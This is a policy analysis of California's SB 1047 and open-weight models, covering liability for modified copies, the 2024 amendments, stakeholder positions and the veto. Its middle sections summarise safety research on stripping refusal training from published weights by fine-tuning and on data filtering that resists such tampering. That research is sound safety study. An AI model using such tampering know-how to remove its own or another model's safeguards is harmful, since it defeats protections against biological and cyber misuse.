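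Supporters agreed that the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases would stop some models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June that it would do so only in "extreme cases". Mowshowitz told the journalist Timothy B. Lee in an interview for Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

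By the summer, most critics argued that the legal risk would lead developers to keep their weights private. Lee made this argument about the 3 July text. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) predicted the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI". In September, 228 people signed *Open Letter*, which asked Newsom to veto the bill. One signatory, a scientist at Nvidia, added that the bill would make it "far too risky" for big organisations to publish weights. Ball wrote that the August text made open models "challenging, if not impossible" at the frontier, by which he meant the frontier in future years, not in 2024.

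Brooks also looked ahead, warning that several "benign models" might soon be large enough for the bill to cover them.

### The argument for a ban in practice

Lee's article contains most of what is needed for a careful version of the argument about legal risk:

1. A developer's duties covered copies that other people had modified.
2. Other people can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards.
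3. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards, its developer therefore could not show that it had taken reasonable care.
4. Developers facing that liability would not publish.

The first step is about the bill, the second is about technology, the third combines the first two, and the fourth is a prediction about how companies behave.

### Duties over modified copies

The enrolled text, as reproduced in AGORA, supports the claim about modified copies. Its duties on testing, safeguards and release all took modified versions into account, so publishing a model could be unlawful because of what other people were likely to do with it. Cheap fine-tunes may have fallen outside the definition of a derivative, but the testing duty still covered them.

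Brooks relied mainly on the weaker cybersecurity clause, which covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

In June, the Assembly committee pointed out that the original developer would be responsible for the model's safety until someone fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the minimum compute for a covered model, and said it was "not clear that this is possible". According to leaked figures it cited, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many.

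The committee responded by letting a regulator adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. A much lower threshold would have relieved original developers of responsibility for more modified models, but it would have classed the hobbyists and small companies that modify those models as developers. The $10 million floor prevented this, but it left the company that had published the weights responsible for every modification that cost less.

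### How durable are safeguards on published weights?

Training a model to refuse requests changes how it responds more than what it knows, and further training can undo it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss. They produced a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and still did as well as the original on general benchmarks, including a test of graduate-level science questions.

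Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing ones within several hundred steps of further training (rounds of adjustments to the weights), and often sooner.

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge by removing it from the training text. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, a program first searched the text for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two such terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total. A less strict filter passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which kept those it classified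 as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions related to biological threats. In one format that made guessing harder, they scored no better than chance. The researchers then trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering withstood this more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training did. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly weakened the added safeguards.

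This is the best evidence that a developer can give published weights a lasting safeguard, but the attacks were small. Each took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $70 at $2 per GPU-hour, and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. If resistance grew in proportion to the size of a model's training, which nobody has shown, a model that cost $100 million to train would withstand about $55,000 of retraining, while SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for modifications costing millions.

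The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Adding other safeguards helped, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a model adds little in such cases if a person could find the same information with an ordinary search. SB 1047's exclusion for publicly accessible information followed similar reasoning.

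Partial filtering may achieve very little. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. Filtering may also work less well for hacking than for biology, because hacking depends on programming skills that developers want their models to have.

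Newer work has not changed this conclusion. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering, because earlier studies had used such different attacks and measures that their results were hard to reproduce or compare. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) found that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. A developer that published weights in 2026 still had to assume that a determined user could remove the model's refusals, though it could be somewhat more confident about specialised knowledge that the model had never learned.

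### Showing reasonable care without safeguards

Step 3 applies only to models that are dangerous once their safeguards are removed. A developer that can show its model is not dangerous even then has a good defense against a charge of carelessness. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows how a company might demonstrate this, although the model was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to have covered it.

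Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure budget for GPU time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained two versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI planned to release, one to be as capable as possible in biology and the other in hacking. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

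OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below that level. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests OpenAI ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek model that could search the web.

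The hacking version improved little. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model could complete any of the simulated network intrusions without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal panel concluded the model had not reached High capability in either field.

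The table compares this work with what SB 1047 would have required.

| Duty in the enrolled bill | What OpenAI did for gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Test for risks from later modifications | Retrained the model as a well-funded attacker might |
| Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm | Measured ability in biology and hacking, but mostly through harmless stand-in tasks |
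| Keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests | Published a general account and withheld the details and the retrained weights |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | Filtered some training data and trained the model to refuse |
| Make the model's actions traceable, as far as reasonably possible | Not part of the study |
| Do not release if an unreasonable risk remains | Released after the panel's review |

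SB 1047 required developers to keep records rather than publish them, so a developer could have withheld the details without breaking that rule. The cost would also have been manageable, because a developer that spent as much on testing as OpenAI's hypothetical attacker would have spent between 1% and 10% of the computing cost of the cheapest covered model.

The bill did make original developers responsible for modifications more expensive than this. At 2024 prices, someone could have spent tens of millions of dollars on fine-tuning before the bill treated them as the new developer. Brooks complained that a model would have to be safe even after "ten million dollars of modification by sophisticated bad actors". But a court deciding what care was reasonable would probably not have expected developers to test every model at that scale, since someone with that much money has other ways to get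 a capable model.

The study has weaknesses that an attorney general could have used. OpenAI was judging its own product. The training sets were fairly small and, for hacking, included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers gave the model simple tools and acknowledged that better ones might have made it more capable. Some results had margins of error of several points. A study like this could still have given a developer a good defense, because SB 1047 required careful investigation rather than certainty.

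### Marginal risk

OpenAI also considered gpt-oss's marginal risk, meaning how much it would add to what people could already do with other open-weight models. A model that can give dangerous help may still have little marginal risk if people can get the same help elsewhere. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's marginal risk, because OpenAI had not retrained the other models to bring out their most dangerous abilities.

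One of the main replies to the ban argument relied on marginal risk. Mowshowitz wrote that if attackers could have caused the harm by other means, the developer of an open model "does not have a problem". This overstated what the bill required, but it would have been hard to argue that a model materially enabled a harm if it gave attackers very little extra help.

The same reasoning can justify a long series of releases that together add a great deal of risk. If each of ten models raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% compared with the one before, each increase looks small, but together they raise it by about 63%. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. SB 1047 partly guarded against it by not letting a developer excuse harmful information on the grounds that another covered model also provided it.

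### Models that are dangerous without safeguards

The argument is much stronger for a model that tests show to be dangerous. The enrolled bill told developers to take safeguards into account "as appropriate" when testing, so a company that hosted such a model might have reduced the risk to a reasonable level by screening requests and closing accounts. It would have lost most of these protections by publishing the weights, so the bill could have allowed it to host the model but not to publish it.

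Even the most careful testing would not have solved this problem. The developer would have had to remove the dangerous ability in a lasting way, persuade a court that the risk was reasonable even if the ability remained, or keep the weights private. Mowshowitz accepted this consequence, writing that if the bill hampered open models more than closed ones, it would be because open models were more dangerous.

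Lee doubted that a developer could defend a risky release by pointing to its benefits. A model that helps attackers find flaws in software also helps defenders find them, and the defensive uses might be worth more. The bill did not mention this trade-off, but it left "unreasonable risk" undefined. A court would probably have started from negligence law, which usually treats a risk as unreasonable if it outweighs the benefits of taking it.

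Suppose that publishing a model would bring $2 billion of benefits, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that causes $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so publishing looks reasonable. If the chance were one in four, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion, which exceeds the benefits, and publishing would no longer look reasonable. Real estimates would be far less certain, and few judges would want to apply this calculation to human lives.

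Ball raised a different worry, that users could trick nearly any 2024 model into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, depending on what the phrase meant. Ball described giving such instructions as a critical harm in itself, but the enrolled bill's definition also required the attack to result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

### How capable open-weight models had become by 2026

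Ball argued in August 2024 that models were not yet dangerous enough to justify the bill, but that if they became so, the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with the danger. Ball and Mowshowitz therefore disagreed more about whether dangerous open models were coming soon than about what the bill would do to them.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that open-weight models had become much better at hacking, although estimates of how far they trailed closed models differ. In July, British and American government institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which evaluated Moonshot AI's model. One of its tests measured whether a model could turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind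 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap was smaller in a test by the evaluation company Vals, where DeepSeek came only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a restricted group, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026).

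These results come from different models and tests, so they do not show that the gap closed between July and November. Even a gap of six to seven months, as estimated, would give defenders little time. If a company restricts a hacking model because it is dangerous, anyone may be able to download a similar one within the year.

The evidence on biology is less direct. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High risk in biology as a precaution. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If that held for biology, open-weight models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach that level if progress continued, and that developers would then need new methods to keep releasing weights safely.

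A score at that level would not have made a release unlawful under SB 1047. The developer would still have had to consider how likely a critical harm was and how much its model added to those already available. But a study like the one on gpt-oss would no longer have been as reassuring, and research on safeguards had not yet provided another basis for reassurance.

### Would a cautious company have published?

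Whether companies would have kept their weights private depends partly on how lawyers react to uncertainty about the law. Lee thought big companies would be cautious if some readings of the law exposed them to millions of dollars in liability. At a public event with Wiener in July 2024, Andrew Ng said it would be hard to know what the bill required.

Supporters replied that developers would have decided for themselves whether to release a model. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime. Under the enrolled text, a developer would not have needed anyone's approval to release a model, and would have had up to 30 days after release to send its first compliance statement to the Attorney General. The June text had come closer to requiring permission, because from 2028 developers would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor before release. The enrolled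 bill replaced this with yearly audits from 2026, which did not have to precede release.

The bill had no approval process, so developers also couldn't get definite confirmation that they could release a model. A company could publish a model in good faith and learn years later, after an attack, that a court considered the risk unreasonable. Ball called the result "a kind of purgatory" for open models, in which they would remain legal while the law tended towards restricting them. Ball also expected the state's guidance to become binding in practice.

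The bill's instruction to compare developers with their peers could have helped or hurt those that published model weights. If several companies had published similar models after similar tests, each could have cited the others. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned in a comment on *Open Letter* that the safest course would be "to do exactly what everyone else is doing". If most leading developers hosted their models, that incentive would have discouraged publishing.

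Companies also had reasons to accept some legal risk. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that the company had saved billions of dollars by sharing its hardware designs and that he hoped for similar benefits from open models. The civil penalty for a first violation would have been small compared with those savings. Damages could have been far larger, but companies already faced some of that risk under existing negligence law.

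Nobody can observe what developers would have done under SB 1047, and statements from 2024 are poor evidence because companies had an interest in predicting the worst. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. This shows real alarm, but moving might not have helped, because the enrolled text did not make clear whether the law would apply only to Californian companies or to any model distributed in the state, a question Ball had raised in February.

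According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. His argument is plausible for a model with reassuring test results. If the results were ambiguous, a company would have had to weigh the benefits of publishing against the risk of a lawsuit, and Lee's prediction seems at least as likely as Wiener's.

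### Would the bill have spread to ordinary models?

No open-weight model was above the thresholds in the summer of 2024, so SB 1047 would not have affected any already in use. Critics replied that this would soon change. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed only about 2.6 times as much compute to reach 10^26 FLOP, and Brooks pointed out that training budgets were growing severalfold each year.

Lee noted that growth might not bring many models under the bill. Developers were learning to get better results from medium-sized models, and chips were getting cheaper, while regulators could not lower the $100 million threshold. If these trends continued, Lee wrote, companies might never need to spend that much on a frontier model, and the bill could become ineffective. Lee also described a middle scenario in which costs would rise enough to bring the best open models under the bill but not enough to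 stop companies from giving them away. The market might then split into powerful closed models and much weaker open ones.

Efficiency mattered more than Brooks expected. By late 2026 it was unclear whether any open-weight model had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and even most of that year's Claude models had not. SB 1047 might therefore not have covered some of the open models that did well in hacking tests.

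Even if the bill had covered many more models, coverage alone would not have prevented their release. The developer of a large but harmless model would have had to write a protocol, test the model, pay for audits and file statements, which would have been a burden, particularly for a nonprofit.

### A verdict on each claim

SB 1047 did not ban open release as such. The February text came close to banning it for covered models whose developers could not certify their safety. The enrolled text did not come close, and this follows from its wording, regardless of what models can do.

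SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Dangerous capabilities alone would not have been enough to block a release. The rule applied to both open and closed models, but in practice it would have been stricter for open ones as long as users could remove their safeguards, which better methods might prevent. How many models it would have stopped depends on how dangerous they are and how much they add to what is already available.

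The claim that legal risk would have ended open release at the frontier was too strong in 2024. A developer could have tested a model without its safeguards and, if the model added little risk, published it with a good legal defence. The claim became more plausible as open-weight models improved at hacking, because fewer frontier models were likely to pass such a test. It also depends on how courts would have interpreted "unreasonable risk" and how cautious companies would have been, which are both unknown because the bill was vetoed.

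The prediction that SB 1047 would eventually ban ordinary open models was mostly wrong. As training budgets grew, harmless models could have become subject to the bill's duties, but not to its ban on release. The number of models covered would have depended on the cost of training, and by 2026 developers could build very capable models below the threshold.

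## What the 2024 amendments gave up and whose support they won

When Wiener first narrowed the shutdown duty and the fine-tuning rules in June 2024, Mowshowitz asked who would change their mind as a result. Hardly anyone did, and by September the AI company Anthropic was the only prominent critic that had come to favour the bill. Most of what Anthropic had asked for did not concern open weights.

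In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), Wiener said the August amendments responded to Anthropic and others in the industry. He said they built on earlier changes made "to accommodate the unique needs of the open source community".

### Changes for open-weight developers

The shutdown duty shows that a concession could do little to win over critics. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI companies, pointed out that the June rewrite still did not clearly exempt downloaded copies from the duty. The drafters closed this gap before the final vote, but the firm did not soften its opposition, and its partner Martin Casado dismissed the August amendments as "window dressing", according to SC Media.

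| Amendment | Objection it answered | Who had asked | Who moved afterwards | What the bill's supporters lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown only of copies the developer controls (June, completed in August) | Nobody can switch off downloaded copies | Open-source developers, the California Chamber of Commerce, Andreessen Horowitz | No leading critic | Any duty to be able to stop published copies |
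| Heavily fine-tuned versions get a new developer (June, revised by July) | The original developer would answer for other people's models indefinitely | Critics of the bill, and Mowshowitz, who supported it | No leading critic | Very little, since the new developer took over the duties |
| $10 million floor for fine-tuners (August) | Cheaper computing would turn small groups into developers | Anthropic, in a different form | Anthropic | The chance to cover cheaper fine-tuning later |
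| Only a person's own fine-tuning counts (August) | Downloaders cannot know how much fine-tuning a model has already had | Open-source developers | No leading critic | Clear responsibility for models that many strangers improve in turn |
| Open-source seat on the Board of Frontier Models (June) | The regulator might neglect open-source developers | Unclear | No leading critic | Very little |

In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to create a Board of Frontier Models, which would supervise the new Frontier Model Division. The governor would appoint three of its five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. In August, Wiener enlarged the board to nine, adding members with expertise in weapons of mass destruction, the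 cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and AI safety. The open-source community kept its seat, but its share of the votes fell from a fifth to a ninth.

The June text also required the division to appoint an advisory committee on open-source AI. Andreessen Horowitz saw this as a threat, arguing that the bill already set minimum duties for every covered model, so the committee's guidelines could only add to them, and that a court might use the guidelines to judge what was reasonable. But the guidelines could also have helped an open-weight developer by giving it an official description of careful release to cite in court. The committee probably disappeared in August along with the division, since Calvin did not list it among the responsibilities that moved elsewhere.

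### Changes that did not concern open weights

The second group of amendments addressed complaints that closed-model companies also had. Some of these changes helped open-weight developers too, but none depended on whether a developer published its weights.

| Amendment | Objection it answered | Who had asked | Who moved afterwards | What the bill's supporters lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million cost test, replacing the benchmark test (June) | The bill would reach start-ups and academics as computing got cheaper | Industry lobbyists, according to Mowshowitz | No leading critic | Coverage of capable models that are cheap to train |
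| Civil penalties only after harm or imminent risk (August) | The state could punish companies before anyone knew which precautions worked | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fines for carelessness that happened to do no harm |
| No Frontier Model Division (August) | A new agency would have broad, vague powers | Anthropic | Anthropic | A specialised regulator |
| No penalty of perjury (August) | Developers might face prosecution over uncertain predictions | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic | A criminal penalty for lying |
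| Specific tests recorded before deployment instead of before training (August) | Developers cannot plan every test months ahead | Anthropic | Anthropic | Assurance that developers had not picked tests to suit the finished model |
| Reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance (August) | The old standard was unclear | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wanted a clearer definition | Anthropic | A standard that was probably stricter |
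| No uniform price schedules for models and computing (August) | Price rules had nothing to do with safety | Anthropic, start-ups | Anthropic | Nothing that affected safety |

The limit on civil penalties was supporters' largest concession. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on computing power, skipped the tests in its safety protocol and released the model, and nothing went wrong. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $10 million. Under the August text, that penalty would have applied only if the release caused harm or an imminent threat. If one such release in a hundred did so, the expected penalty for skipping the tests would have fallen from as much as $10 million to about $100,000, probably less than the tests would cost. Damages would have made a disaster more expensive for the developer, but a company that skips tests probably does not expect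 one.

Brookings called this the most significant amendment and thought it greatly weakened the bill's protection. But it overstated the change when it added that the Attorney General could now sue only when harm was imminent or had already happened. The state could still ask for an injunction, a court order to obey the law, though Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. So a developer that ignored its protocol might have been ordered to follow it but not fined for ignoring it.

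The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, accredited auditors, published anonymised safety reports and charged fees to fund its work. Wiener removed it after complaints about the overhead. Three of its powers went to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. Ball objected in Hyperdimensional that the division still existed "in all but name". That fairly describes the powers that moved, but it omits the loss of staff who would have read developers' submissions.

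Until August, the bill would have required a developer to sign, under penalty of perjury, a yearly certificate assessing its model's risks. Andreessen Horowitz feared that executives would be prosecuted for leaving out an unlikely catastrophe, and that lawyers would therefore advise them to list every risk they could think of, making the certificates useless. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator went further, promoting the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings explained that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified, and that prosecutors seldom bring such cases. The August text replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance" under the ordinary rules on lying to a public agency. Supporters gave up little of practical value with this change and removed one of their opponents'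 most effective arguments.

The change to testing was also modest, but it had a drawback. Before August, a developer had to name specific tests in its protocol before it began training. Anthropic objected that training can take several months and that nobody can describe every later test in repeatable detail so far in advance. Calvin accepted that testing involves trial and revision. But a developer that names its tests first cannot drop one after seeing that its model does badly on it, and medical researchers register their trials for the same reason. Under the August text, developers still needed a protocol before training, but they could choose the specific tests once they had the model.

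Supporters also gained from the August amendments. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the state. The rules for auditors became binding, and audits were to start two years earlier.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic (2024) set out its terms on 23 July in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as it stood and wanted to replace what it called "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide its contents. The state would act before any harm only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a weak protocol had contributed to it, the developer would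 share liability.

In the letter, Anthropic asked for every August change in the second table, although on reasonable care it asked only that courts consider the quality of a developer's protocol. It also made several requests that Wiener did not grant: to drop the rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, to allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting incidents, to limit whistleblower protection to a developer's own employees, and to delete the clause on "other grave harms".

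The Attorney General kept the power to seek injunctions over any part of the bill, which went beyond Anthropic's proposal. But Anthropic had been willing to let the state act against a company that published no protocol, or lied about one, even if no harm followed, and the amended bill did not allow its main civil penalty in those cases.

Anthropic also helped shape the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which Calvin listed among the changes for open source. It had proposed treating a fine-tuned version as a new model once the fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The final bill set the floor at $10 million but kept its compute threshold for fine-tuning, which cost about $42 million to reach at 2024 prices. Anthropic's formula would therefore have been stricter than the bill for a model that cost $100 million to train, making someone a developer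 after $10 million of fine-tuning, but more lenient for models that cost more than about $420 million. It would also have brought back a problem from the June text, because fine-tuners would have needed to know what the original developer had spent.

Anthropic had promised to support the bill if Wiener accepted all its amendments, but said it "may or may not" do so if he accepted only some. On 21 August, a day before the final amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the old bill and the company's proposal. Anthropic (2024) said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It still worried about injunctions and about how the agency's guidance, the compulsory audits and the duty of reasonable care would work together. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) counted Anthropic,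 like Microsoft, among the companies that had neither formally endorsed nor opposed the bill.

None of this required Anthropic to accept the open-source case. It does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so responsibility for versions made by others would have burdened it little. Anthropic defended that responsibility in its July letter. It argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but a developer can train an AI model to avoid destructive behaviour and so has a duty to look into how others might misuse it. The argument works best for a hosted model, because users of published weights can remove that training.

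### Who moved, who softened and who did not

| Actor | Before the August amendments | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would support the bill only if amended | Thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Moved |
| Mozilla | Asked for fundamental changes | Welcomed some changes, still opposed | Softened |
| EleutherAI, Hugging Face | Signed the same letter as Mozilla | Did not sign Mozilla's later statement | Unclear |
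| Meta | Opposed | Opposed | None |
| OpenAI | No public position | Opposed | Came out against the bill |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Opposed | None |
| AI Alliance | Raised concerns in May | Had the same concerns, favoured a veto | None |
| Fei-Fei Li | Opposed | No sign of a change over SB 1047 | None known |
| Andrew Ng | Opposed | Celebrated the veto | None |
| Yann LeCun | Opposed | No sign of a change | None known |
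| Yoshua Bengio | Strongly in favour | In favour | None |
| Vitalik Buterin | Unclear | Praised the bill | Unclear |
| Elon Musk | No public position | In favour | Came out for the bill |

In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued after the bill passed, Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes". The only provision it singled out was the power to revise the compute threshold, because nothing obliged the state to raise the threshold as AI proved safe. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked in a joint letter of 8 August for regular updates in consultation with the open-source community. The final bill provided for this consultation and for yearly updates from 2027, but it did not require an update to raise the threshold. The danger was limited, since no agency could lower the $100 million test.

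Two Democrats in Congress softened their criticism in a similar way. In a letter of 7 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that liability for misuse would stop companies releasing open models, and that nobody would build a product on a model whose developer could "pull the plug at any time". Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited Wiener with "great improvements", particularly the public reporting, and no longer mentioned kill switches. They still opposed the bill because they thought it would push developers towards closed models while doing little against terrorists, who could download a model released in another state. The trade association SIIA also acknowledged positive changes but kept its main objection, that oversight belonged with the federal government.

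Meta had complained in June that the bill imposed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and a duty to meet testing standards that did not yet exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In September, MLex still listed Meta as an opponent, along with Google and OpenAI. The AI Alliance, which includes Meta, called for a veto and repeated that the bill would make start-ups more dependent on closed systems.

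OpenAI's letter came after the August amendments and had little to do with them. Fortune (2024) reported that the company argued the bill would drive businesses out of California and that Congress should regulate AI instead. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI also considered risks such as biological weapons a federal matter. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any single provision. He also called the threat of departures a "tired argument", since the bill would apply to any company serving Californians.

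Three well-known researchers opposed the bill on behalf of open source. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford claimed that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI. Brookings noted that she said this after the June rewrite, though the gap that Andreessen Horowitz found makes her claim more understandable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told people not to worry about Meta, but warned in remarks quoted by The Nation (2024) that without open models "AI start-ups will just die". Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) in July that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. After the veto, he wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and added that he thought open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised.

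The bill's best-known supporters did not need the amendments to back it. On 7 August, before the largest concessions, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the stricter text the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, wrote on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill, citing his long-held belief in regulating AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also praised the bill, but it is unclear how far the amendments influenced him.

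### Why the concessions did not win over the critics

Some critics objected to regulating models at all, so no amendment could have satisfied them. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight business and policy groups accepted that the amendments were made in good faith, but wrote that the changes could not fix a bill that "regulates model development instead of misuse". In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on 23 August, a business coalition wrote that no amount of clarification could fix the bill. Andreessen Horowitz thought existing laws against weapons and cyberattacks were enough.

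These groups also based new complaints on earlier concessions. Wiener had added the $100 million test to keep small developers out of the bill. NetChoice and its allies objected that nobody could work out the "average market price" of cloud computing, because large customers negotiate their own discounts. The Chamber's coalition complained that the bill used computing power and cost as its tests instead of capability, two months after Wiener had deleted the capability test. Both complaints have some merit, but neither is evidence that a better-drafted threshold would have changed any votes.

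SB 53 later gave limited evidence of whether such concessions win over opponents. It has no duty of care over modified copies and no ban on release. Two signatories of the NetChoice letter, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, still opposed it when it was before the Assembly in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed it unless amended.

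Other critics objected to the duty that remained. Wiener told MLex that developers would not be responsible once someone had turned an open model into what was effectively a different one. But that took tens of millions of dollars of fine-tuning, and below that level the original developer still had to take reasonable care over what others did with its model. The Chamber's coalition listed this first among the core concerns that the amendments had not addressed, giving the example of a stranger who fine-tunes a model on data about biological weapons. The coalition exaggerated when it added that developers would be "automatically liable", because the state would have had to prove a violation. Lofgren's two letters fit this explanation well. Her complaint about kill switches disappeared once Wiener had narrowed the shutdown duty, but her complaint about the pressure towards closed models remained.

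Li's case suggests the same. When Newsom signed SB 53, she and her co-authors on his expert group praised it for moving towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report, in a statement published by the Office of the Governor of California (2025). She evidently did not object to every law aimed at the developers of large models. The statement is not conclusive, because SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in many other ways and drew on her group's work. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, and by then described SB 1047 as plagued by "prescriptive technical mandates", a harsher judgment than it had given Newsom a year earlier.

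Ball's account suggests that one person could have both motives. He had found Anthropic's proposal sensible and hoped for a compromise. When the amended text appeared, he still objected to the duty over other people's fine-tunes, and noted that the bill did not address what should happen if a safeguard against such fine-tunes made a model less useful. But he admitted that part of his reaction might come from facing "any compromise" on a bill he had always thought fundamentally flawed.

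Anthropic told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its backers underrated the harm done by unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". By the time Wiener removed the perjury clause and the division, critics had been campaigning against them for months. The delay may explain some of the anger, but removing them earlier would still have left open-weight developers responsible for modified copies.

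Wiener had little room to give way on whether developers stayed responsible for altered versions of their models. If a developer's duty had ended as soon as anyone altered its model, it could have complied by testing only the version with its refusals intact, even though an attacker would use one with them removed. Mowshowitz had argued in June that anyone who thought any change at all should end the original developer's responsibility was really saying that open-weight developers should not be responsible for anything.

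## The veto of SB 1047 and its reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline to act on it. If he had done nothing, the bill would have become law, as Lazzaro explained in *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* (2024). Two-thirds of each house could have overridden the veto, though the Legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979, according to the law firm Covington & Burling. The bill's final vote in the Senate, 30 to 9, exceeded two-thirds, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short.

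### The argument in the veto message

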